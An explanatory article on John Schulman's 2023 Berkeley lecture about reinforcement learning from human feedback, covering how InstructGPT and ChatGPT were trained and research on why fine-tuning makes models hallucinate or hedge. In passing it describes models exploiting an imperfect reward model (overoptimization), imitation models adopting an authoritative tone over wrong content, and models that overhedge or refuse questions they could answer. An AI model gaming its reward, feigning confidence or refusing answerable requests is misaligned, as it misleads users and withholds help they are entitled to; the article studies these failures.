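# John Schulman's 2023 Berkeley talk on reinforcement learning from human feedback

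## The lecture, its audience and how ChatGPT was trained

On 19 April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, gave a public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on why chatbots make things up and what their developers could do about it. He focused on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes its own answers and is trained to favour those that people will probably prefer. Schulman had led the work of building ChatGPT with this method, and OpenAI had released it less than five months earlier. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he argued that training a model to copy human answers can teach it to hallucinate, that is, to present false or invented statements as fact. He said reinforcement learning can then teach it when to answer and when to admit doubt, though he thought that several hard problems remained.

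### The speaker and the occasion

Schulman had been a graduate student at Berkeley. During the visit, he told Kara Manke of Berkeley News that he had studied physics at Caltech and then come to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience. His last laboratory rotation was with Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist whose group worked on helicopter control and towel-folding robots, and he liked it enough to ask to change departments. He worked on getting a two-armed robot to tie knots, with surgical stitching in mind, and came to think that the methods of the day were too brittle because each demonstration needed so much engineering of its own. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data had just begun to do well in computer vision. Schulman wondered how to apply them to robotics and settled on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward.

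Schulman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and finished his doctorate the next year. The speaker biography from his host, UC Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS), credits him with two of the field's basic algorithms, TRPO and PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization, published in 2017) improves a model in small, limited steps so that one bad update doesn't wreck it, and OpenAI later used it for the final stage of RLHF. Schulman has since left the company. Patel (2026) introduced him as chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI developer, in the September podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

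UC Berkeley EECS billed the talk as a Distinguished Lecture titled "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges". Seating was limited, and the department streamed the lecture live on YouTube. It was part of a series of public lectures on AI that spring, according to the university's podcast, Berkeley Talks, which later released it as the episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

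The Decoder gives the talk a different title, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT". TruthGPT was Elon Musk's name for the "honest" language model that his company X.AI wanted to build. Musk complained that ChatGPT invented things and that it favored certain political beliefs. Schulman's lecture was about the first complaint. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, lists 23 chapters for the recording, and none of them mentions politics. They start with hallucination and behavior cloning, continue with "Does the model know", "When should you hedge", long answers and looking things up on the web, and end with open problems.

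### Three stages of training

OpenAI published only some details of how it trained ChatGPT. Its launch announcement outlined the method, with conversations added to the training data, but gave no dataset sizes or equations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes both in its detailed description of InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner. Schulman is one of the paper's twenty authors.

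InstructGPT began as GPT-3, which had already been pretrained. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and learns most of its facts in the process. The resulting model is good at continuing text, which isn't the same as answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, shows the difference with a more recent model, Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

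The second stage was behavior cloning, which most of the literature calls supervised fine-tuning. After a screening test, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers, to write example answers or compare a model's answers. They wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. As in pretraining, the model learned to predict the next piece of text, but the text was now a labeler's answer to a request. Some of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model. The labelers had to write others themselves because customers at first seldom phrased their requests as instructions. The team sorted a related set of prompts by use and found that nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and about an eighth were open questions of fact.

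Behavior cloning has an obvious limit, in that it shows the model one acceptable answer per prompt and never a bad one. RLHF, the third stage, works on whole answers and supplies negative feedback too, as Lambert points out. It starts with comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had the model produce between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked a labeler to rank them; nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. With rankings for some 33,000 prompts the team trained a reward model, a second language model altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, instead of text. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity (the loss) small:

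−log σ(s_w − s_l)

Here s_w is the score of the answer the labeler preferred, and s_l is the score of the rejected one. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and σ(s_w − s_l) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would choose the preferred answer.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The gap is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.31. If the reward model had reversed the scores, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push harder to move the scores. A correct gap of 3 leaves a loss of only 0.05. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. This is why the team shifted the whole scale afterwards so that the scores of the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

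The resulting reward model predicts a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose comparisons they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. That is respectable for a matter of taste, but the score guiding the next step still differs from a given person's preference more than a quarter of the time.

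In that next step people drop out of the loop. The team took about 31,000 further prompts, with no human answers attached. The behavior-cloned model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the first model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The thing to be maximized was the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log [π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

In this formula, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The fraction divides the answer's probability under the model being trained (π_RL) by its probability under the behavior-cloned model that training started from (π_SFT), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as probable, its score drops by 2.3β. The penalty is usually called the "KL penalty" because the logarithm, averaged over answers from the model being trained, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,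 a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments. It was trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores can be badly off on strange ones. Without the penalty, training would tend to find strange answers that happen to score well, which Ouyang and colleagues call overoptimization. They also found that after RLHF the model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage removed most of this decline, and the version they call InstructGPT includes that mixture.

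### Who invented the method

Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, recommended the lecture in May 2023 and called Schulman the "creator of RLHF that powers GPT-4". Schulman claims less credit, and earlier papers support his account.

In the late 2000s, before OpenAI existed, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built TAMER, a framework in which a person watches a program act and rewards it by hand. TAMER learned a model that predicted the person's rewards, then took whichever action the model rated highest at that moment, ignoring later consequences, according to *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019).

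The version of the method closest to today's came in 2017 with "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences", whose first author, Paul Christiano, had recently joined OpenAI's safety team. The paper applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots, and members of the same team later applied it to language models that summarize text. Schulman told Manke that there "had been papers about this for a while", named Christiano's as the first that resembled OpenAI's current practice, and said he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training. Ouyang and colleagues also trace their method to Christiano's paper, and their own paper lists Christiano, but not Schulman, among its primary authors. Schulman still played a large part, as lead author of PPO and leader of the team that turned the method into a widely used product.

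### What RLHF changed for users

The most direct evidence is that labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the plain GPT-3 of the same size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when the team gave GPT-3 carefully chosen examples to steer it. Labelers even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Behavior cloning accounted for a good part of the improvement, and RLHF improved the results further.

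To check whether the model had merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it, the team also tested it with a separate group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original group. But both groups came from the same vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues say they matched the model to the preferences of particular labelers and researchers, not to human values in general.

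For an ordinary user, the change was mostly in how the model replied. Lambert gives Tülu 3 405B, a model that has been through RLHF and other later training, the same half-sentence about the president in 2006, and it replies with two sentences that give Bush's name and the dates of his terms. Lambert says behavior cloning teaches a model to reply to questions, and RLHF shapes the tone and format that people now expect from a chatbot. RLHF has since become one part of a longer training sequence, in which developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

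OpenAI didn't expect much from ChatGPT. Schulman told Manke that the company had already finished training the stronger GPT-4 by the time it released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, so nobody there was very excited about the weaker model. Thirty or forty friends and relatives had tried the chatbot beforehand and liked it, but "no one really raved about it". He thought it succeeded mainly because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. He also thought it had perhaps just crossed a threshold in how rarely it made things up. He gave no measurements to support this impression, but it helps explain why he spent his lecture on that problem.

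### How the talk spread

Schulman's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is a 64-minute recording of the lecture, and specialists began recommending it within days. Nando de Freitas, a machine-learning researcher then at Google DeepMind, called it a "brilliant talk by one of the best RL researchers in the world" on Twitter on 24 April. Fan recommended it on 12 May as an antidote to "AI FOMO and fear-mongering videos".

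By then many people were encountering the argument secondhand. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg had wondered why anyone would bother with reinforcement learning when copying good answers seemed to work well enough. Schulman gave him a reason in the first half of the lecture, arguing that copying teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Goldberg (2023) explained this at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He acknowledged adding points that Schulman "did not say explicitly", so his note can't stand in for a transcript. Readers were commenting on it by 22 April, three days after the lecture. Some thanked him for the clarity, and one objected that InstructGPT's own results on invented facts seemed to show the opposite.

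Researchers began citing the lecture almost at once, although it had no accompanying paper. In May 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a Berkeley paper on training small models to imitate ChatGPT, listed Schulman in its references along with Goldberg's note. A year later, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) cited the YouTube video directly, under the spelling "Shulman". *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) cited the lecture as a source for one of the three competing explanations it tested. According to that explanation, behavior cloning rewards a model for answering every training question, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows.

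## How copying human answers can teach a model to make things up

Schulman sorted hallucinations roughly into two kinds, according to The Decoder. In the first, a model continues a pattern by failing to express uncertainty, accepting a false premise in the question, or building on a mistake it made a few lines earlier. In the second, it guesses wrong. If someone asks a chatbot why Einstein won his second Nobel Prize (he won only one), a fluent explanation would be pattern completion. A wrong birth year for a minor novelist is more likely a bad guess. The two kinds overlap, since a bad guess does the most damage when the model gives no sign that it's guessing.

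### Reading from a store of facts

In Schulman's account, pretraining leaves the network with a kind of knowledge graph, a store of facts with links between them. Fine-tuning then learns a function that mostly just retrieves facts from this store and outputs them as text. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* cites Schulman for the view that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to extract knowledge already in the model.

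Schulman took his examples from Star Wars. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The pretrained model already stores that fact, so the example only teaches it to retrieve the answer and state it.

Suppose the data also include the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" The right answer is "Solo", but that fact is missing from the store, perhaps because the pretraining text is older than the film, so the function has nothing to read. The model still has to produce a film title to match the labeler's answer, so training on this correct answer teaches the model to make up a title.

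Behavior cloning trains the model to minimize −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labeler's answer. Suppose that answer is "Solo", and the model gives it a probability of 50% and splits the rest among other titles. The loss is 0.69. If the model moved a fifth of each title's probability to "I don't know", "Solo" would drop to 40% and the loss would rise to 0.92. Training therefore pushes the probability of "I don't know" toward zero on every question for which a labeler supplied an answer.

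Training on incorrect answers can also cause the opposite error, in which the network withholds information, according to The Decoder's summary. For example, a labeler who has never heard of the Han Solo film might write "I don't know" when the model has already learned the title. Training on that answer teaches the model to withhold information it has.

### Why labelers cannot avoid it

Ideally, the example answers would contain only information the network already has, but the people who write them usually can't tell what that is. Finding out takes a lot of computation, even for researchers with full access to a model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran their model 170 times per question, more than 15 million times in total, to sort a set of short factual questions into known and unknown. The resulting labels apply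 only to that model.

The argument is older than the lecture. In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (December 2021), the AI researcher Leo Gao put it in a more general form: a human demonstrator may know more or less than the model, so a model that copies the human will be overconfident or underconfident. He backed this up with an identity from probability theory:

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is what the demonstrator does, and h is information that only the demonstrator has. A model that imitates x without seeing h behaves as if it had guessed h from its own expectations and then treated the guess as something it had observed, so it acts as confidently as someone who knew h.

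The same thing can happen with skills. If a person is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model that's worse at arithmetic will copy the habit and use the calculator too little. Gao worried most that nothing in the model's behavior reveals that it lacked the information. A model that knows more than its demonstrator has a milder problem. It gathers facts it doesn't need, then ignores them and makes a decision as poor as the human's. Gao expected these problems to persist even in superhuman models, because copying never rewards calibration.

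Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, since summarizing a supplied text or writing a story doesn't raise the problem in the same way. He reasoned that when the labeler's answer is new to the model, training can have two results. The model may memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, because people fine-tune chatbots to answer questions outside the training set too. Or it may generalize by learning to make up answers when it doesn't know them, in which case more effective training makes the problem worse.

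Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds". It does establish that the incentive exists, but experiments are needed to determine how strongly a real model responds to it and whether memorizing is harmless, as he assumes.

### Small models that copy ChatGPT

Stanford's Alpaca had just popularized a cheap way to build a chatbot by fine-tuning a small open model on answers from one of OpenAI's larger models. Those answers can include facts that the small model lacks. Schulman made the testable prediction that the small model would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often. Goldberg saw a further risk, that the small model might copy ChatGPT's refusals and decline questions it could have answered.

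The following month, the Berkeley team tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98% or 99%. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. Asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, one fine-tuned model reproduced ChatGPT's layout of overview, list and summary, but the content was completely wrong.

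This fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because a drop in right answers could have causes other than the models making things up. The team suspected a mismatch between chatty training data and a terse quiz. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 quiz questions and answers that ChatGPT had written raised the scores to 22 and 27, which is evidence against the prediction, since some of those answers were presumably new to the small models too.

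### When the model memorizes

Later experiments by Gekhman and colleagues controlled for what the model already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked the pretrained model each question with ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and counted a fact as unknown if the right answer never came up. By this measure, 36% of the facts were unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

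The model learned the unknown facts slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions was at its best, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at that point, removing the unknown examples hardly changed the results. With further training, the unknown examples reduced accuracy. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

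A simple equation describes the pattern well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning unknown examples that make up another tenth of the set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while learning as many known ones raises it by about 0.7. Learning unknown examples also hurt accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning new facts about where places are could hurt answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving ungrounded answers, much as Schulman had argued.

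Two years later Kaplan and colleagues, a team that included Gekhman, came to a different conclusion. They reproduced the effect in smaller open models, then tested the habit explanation against two others. The model might be running out of room for facts, or new facts might be interfering with similar old ones. To tell the three explanations apart, they taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B that invented places lay in real countries. Some places had name-like labels such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

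The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the labels, which it shouldn't have if fine-tuning merely taught a habit of answering. After training on a million new facts with name-like labels, the model lost 39 percentage points of accuracy on facts it had known. With random identifiers as labels, it lost between 0 and 4 points at every scale tested. It learned the new facts completely in both cases, so a shortage of capacity is also an unlikely cause. With 10,000 new facts, the loss grew as the labels became more name-like, from 2.1 points for random identifiers, through 3.8 and 7.2, to 10.3 for the most name-like labels.

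Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which every name has a key, a list of numbers that represents it internally. One training step on a new fact changes the model's score for a possible answer to an old question by approximately

η · A · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the size of the training step, A depends on the answers involved, and the last term measures the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece nudges its answer for Milan toward Greece as well, because the two names have similar keys. A random identifier overlaps with almost nothing, so its effect on Milan is tiny. The account is qualitative, and it predicts which facts will suffer most better than it predicts by how much.

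The team also tried a remedy based on the interference explanation. They first used known facts to teach a copy of the model the question format, then froze the copy. While training the model on new facts, they penalized it for drifting from the frozen copy's output. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found another part of the mechanism. They invented 3,000 people, taught a small model about 2,000 of them, and fine-tuned it on various mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar people. When all the questions about one attribute, such as university major, concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half even for people it knew. The model also gave less weight to the person's name in the question.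 In a separate run, the team trained the model on unfamiliar people first and then on a batch of familiar ones, which made up a fifth of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar people. The test questions concerned people who weren't in that batch, so the model can't simply have relearned their details. It must have kept most of the facts but had trouble retrieving them.

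So Goldberg was wrong to assume that memorizing is harmless. But these experiments are about forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, whereas Schulman's Han Solo example is about a question the model could never answer. The random identifiers are strong evidence against the habit explanation of forgetting, but they don't settle Schulman's claim. A model that correctly places Milan in Italy may still name a country for a place it has never come across.

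### When the model generalizes

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* tests that claim more directly. Katie Kang and colleagues proposed that a model learns a single "blind guess" for everything it doesn't know, which is the mix of answers that would minimize its loss on the unfamiliar training examples if it ignored the questions. They tested this by training Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D. The more unfamiliar new questions were, the closer the model came to splitting its answers between B and C.

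The next experiments used trivia questions with short written answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions, and how often it answered was unrelated to how familiar the question was. This last result supports Schulman's point about labelers. Because they can't see what information the network has, they can write examples that express doubt but can't reliably match them to the right questions.

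Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it too cautious, even when the examples cover only facts it doesn't know. When Gekhman and colleagues relabeled the unknown half of a training set as "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But it answered only 58.7% of them, so correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, which means the model was withholding some facts it could have given.

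The trivia experiment leaves a gap in the evidence because none of its three training sets consisted of familiar questions alone. A model trained only on confident, correct answers to questions it knows might also guess on unfamiliar ones, in which case the unknown facts wouldn't be the cause. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It describes small models trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. No labeler had taught them to do this, so behavior cloning can't be the only source of the problem.

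The closest test of Schulman's claim appeared in August 2026. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues took 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers and broke each answer into separate claims. For every factual claim, they generated five questions and had the pretrained model, Qwen 3 4B, answer each one twice. They kept the claim if the model could recall it with reasonable consistency. About a fifth of the factual claims failed, which gives an idea of how often ordinary human answers go beyond what a small model can recall. Another model then rewrote each answer without the failed claims, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained.

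To isolate the effect of unknown facts, the team varied the share of known claims but kept the same prompts and the same numbers of ordinary answers (1,777) and refusals (302). They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the biographies' claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused, of 500 | Claims supported | Number of supported claims |
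|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models had seen the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers contained just facts it knew refused often. Unknown facts in the ordinary answers had nearly eliminated the effect of the refusal examples. This closely matches what Schulman described, and it concerns people the model often knew little about to begin with. Reducing the unknown share from 100% to 50% made almost no difference to accuracy, so removing only some of the unknown facts may help little. However, the comparison covers one underlying model and one dataset, and the training answers also contained more claims when all of them were known (16.5 on average, against 12.6 when none were).

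According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta had already acted on the idea by matching the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining. This approach can also make a model less informative. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, their full method raised the share of supported claims in the biographies from 36.0% under ordinary behavior cloning to 56.2%, but it also raised refusals from 4 to 252 and halved the number of supported claims. An earlier method that only removes claims to which the pretrained model assigns low probability reached 45.1% with 3 refusals and hardly any loss of correct claims, so part of the gain doesn't depend on refusing.

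The full method also helped somewhat with questions based on false premises, which lead to the errors Schulman attributes to pattern completion. The model declined 64.1% of these questions, up from 56.6%, but a larger share of its refusals were of valid questions. In a separate test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing.

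## Teaching a model when to answer, hedge or decline

To filter example answers as Becker and colleagues did, someone must first find out what the model knows. Schulman hoped the model could supply this information itself. According to The Decoder, he said language models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions, and so could in theory express uncertainty. His remedy depends on this being true, which is a big assumption.

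### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Much of the evidence at the time came from Anthropic, another AI developer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave pretrained models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability the models assigned to each option's letter with how often that option was correct. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated, so options it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. But when the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the model seemed strongly biased against choosing it. A model with that bias may also say "I don't know" too rarely.

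The team then had models answer open questions and estimate how likely their own answers were to be true. Without worked examples, the estimates stayed around 50%, which made them useless. With 20 examples, the estimates were reasonably calibrated, and the answers a model rated as probably true were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

Schulman assumes that a model has information, before it answers, about whether it will be right. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by adding an extra output to a model and training it to predict whether the model would get a trivia question right. They sampled 30 answers per question and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions the predictions were well calibrated, and a question the model could answer scored higher than one it couldn't 86% of the time. On a test of completing stories, the figure dropped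 to 61%, where chance is 50%, because the model predicted a low chance of success on nearly every question. Training on several kinds of task, including story completion, raised it to 85%. So the model has the information, but a model trained to use it on one kind of question may not be able to use it on another.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) appeared a month before the lecture and lists Schulman as overall lead for reinforcement learning and alignment. It includes two calibration plots for part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after fine-tuning and RLHF. This is awkward for Schulman because the training that was supposed to teach a model to voice its doubts made its confidence less reliable.

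The damage may be mostly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same thing in their own RLHF model and largely corrected it by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities, to 2.5. On a question with two options, this turns a confidence of 95% into 76%. The same setting worked on three tests, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

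Later results conflict on whether post-training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) grouped answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one answer counted together. By this measure, even pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, but post-training or lengthy reasoning before answering could break the calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models were better calibrated at every size, and better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Post-training methods vary widely, so both results may be correct.

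A model's claims about its knowledge can also depend on how a question is worded. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but said it didn't know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model said it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. After training with ESMA, a method that aligns the two kinds of response, the model was consistent in both cases.

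Even perfect calibration wouldn't stop a model from making things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a well-calibrated pretrained model must make certain errors even if its training text contains none. They imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and invalid, where half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Then

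error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday that never appeared in training, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The model can do little better than toss a coin, which makes the sorting error about a half and the error rate close to 1. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it would be a bad model of the text. Calibration gives later training something to work with, and the later training has to teach the model to act on it.

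### Teaching the forms, then the boundaries

Schulman proposed two training steps. The first is behavior cloning on example answers that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. These examples teach the model how to do these things but not when. Reinforcement learning then teaches what he called the "behavioral boundaries", such as when to express doubt and when to answer plainly. Because the model writes its own answers in this step and receives a score for each, the training can reflect what that model gets right, which a labeler writing examples can't see.

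How the boundary comes out depends on the rewards. Suppose a right answer earns r, a wrong one costs w, and abstaining earns a. A model with probability p of being right expects rp − w(1 − p) from answering, so answering pays when

p > (a + w) / (r + w)

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, which cites Schulman's lecture, tests two sets of rewards. In the first, a right answer scores 2, a wrong answer scores −3, and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 60%. In the second, abstaining also scores −3, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining.

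Kang and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 2 7B with each set on multiple-choice and trivia questions. Both versions favored the right answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining guessed at random more often, and the other abstained more often. Schulman's second step worked here as he described it, though on short questions with an answer key instead of human judges.

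Their rewards don't include one for hedged answers, but it's easy to add. Suppose a hedged answer earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, while a plain answer still earns 2 if right and −3 if wrong, and declining earns 0. The best policy is then to decline below 50% confidence, hedge between 50% and 67%, and answer plainly above that. If a hedged answer instead earned half the plain rewards, 1 and −1.5, hedging would never be the best choice, because it would beat declining only above 60% confidence, where a plain answer earns more. The sizes of the rewards therefore matter as well as their order.

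### What comparisons leave out

OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, and Schulman objected that these don't effectively show how much better or more correct one answer is than another. Suppose labelers always rank a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Rewards of 2, 0 and −3 fit that ranking, and so do 2, 0 and −0.1. With the second set, a model should guess whenever its confidence is above about 5%.

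A reward model's scores give some indication of how much better one answer is than another, because they reflect how consistently labelers prefer it. But that consistency doesn't measure how serious an error is, since labelers may prefer a correct date to one that is a year off as consistently as they prefer a safe dose of a drug to a lethal one.

Labelers also make mistakes, often because they lack the information to check a claim. Schulman said RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and a reward model trained on their choices scores those answers higher.

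Instructions to labelers can also make a model hedge too much. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT overhedged. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and discussed the cannonball's density. When asked why it's important to eat socks after meditating, it said there was no clear answer, then offered several theories about the benefits. These answers show that the model had learned to express doubt but not when to do so. The team chose them to illustrate mistakes, so they don't show how common the problem was.

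Long answers make it harder to teach a model when to answer, hedge or decline. Few of them are completely wrong, Schulman said. More often they mix true and false statements, and in an extreme case 100 lines of code might contain one mistake. Other answers contain no false statements but still mislead. A single score for the whole answer doesn't identify which part the model should change.

Kang and colleagues tried scoring each fact separately. They asked a model for biographies and for plots of books and films, and an automatic checker added 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one. The checker was too slow and expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning, so they trained reward models to imitate it.

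The reward models also hallucinated. One was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model, and these contained many true facts that the reward model could not recognize. It learned that unfamiliar claims tend to earn high scores, and then gave high scores to invented ones. This was the Han Solo problem again, now in the reward model. The fix was to train the reward model on answers from the same pretrained model that it was built on. Claims unfamiliar to the reward model were then usually unfamiliar to the model that wrote the answers as well, and mostly false, so the reward model learned to give them low scores.

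| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Behavior cloning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge trained on the model's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The last model produced at least as many true facts as the behavior-cloned one and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an obscure puppet show, the behavior-cloned model described a furry yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy. The last model described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets, which was wrong about the short films but contained much less invented detail. But Kang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so the result may not carry over to a general chatbot.

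### The InstructGPT objection

The reader who objected to Goldberg's note had a point. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models made things up when responding to customers' requests, and their chart shows that InstructGPT did so more often than the model fine-tuned with behavior cloning alone. If behavior cloning causes hallucination and RLHF fixes it, InstructGPT should have made things up less often.

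InstructGPT still hallucinated much less than plain GPT-3, at a rate of 21% against 41%. But this comparison gives Schulman's argument little support, because the improvement came from behavior cloning, the supposed cause of hallucination.

The hallucination figures cover only tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. A model can fail at this regardless of what it remembers, and Goldberg had expressly excluded such tasks from the argument about copying. So the result doesn't test whether behavior cloning teaches a model to invent facts it was never taught.

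On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, most of the RLHF models were modestly more truthful and informative than GPT-3, though the smallest version of InstructGPT was slightly worse. When the prompt told the models to say "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to say that instead of a confident falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. This is closer to the behavior Schulman wanted, but the models needed an explicit instruction to produce it.

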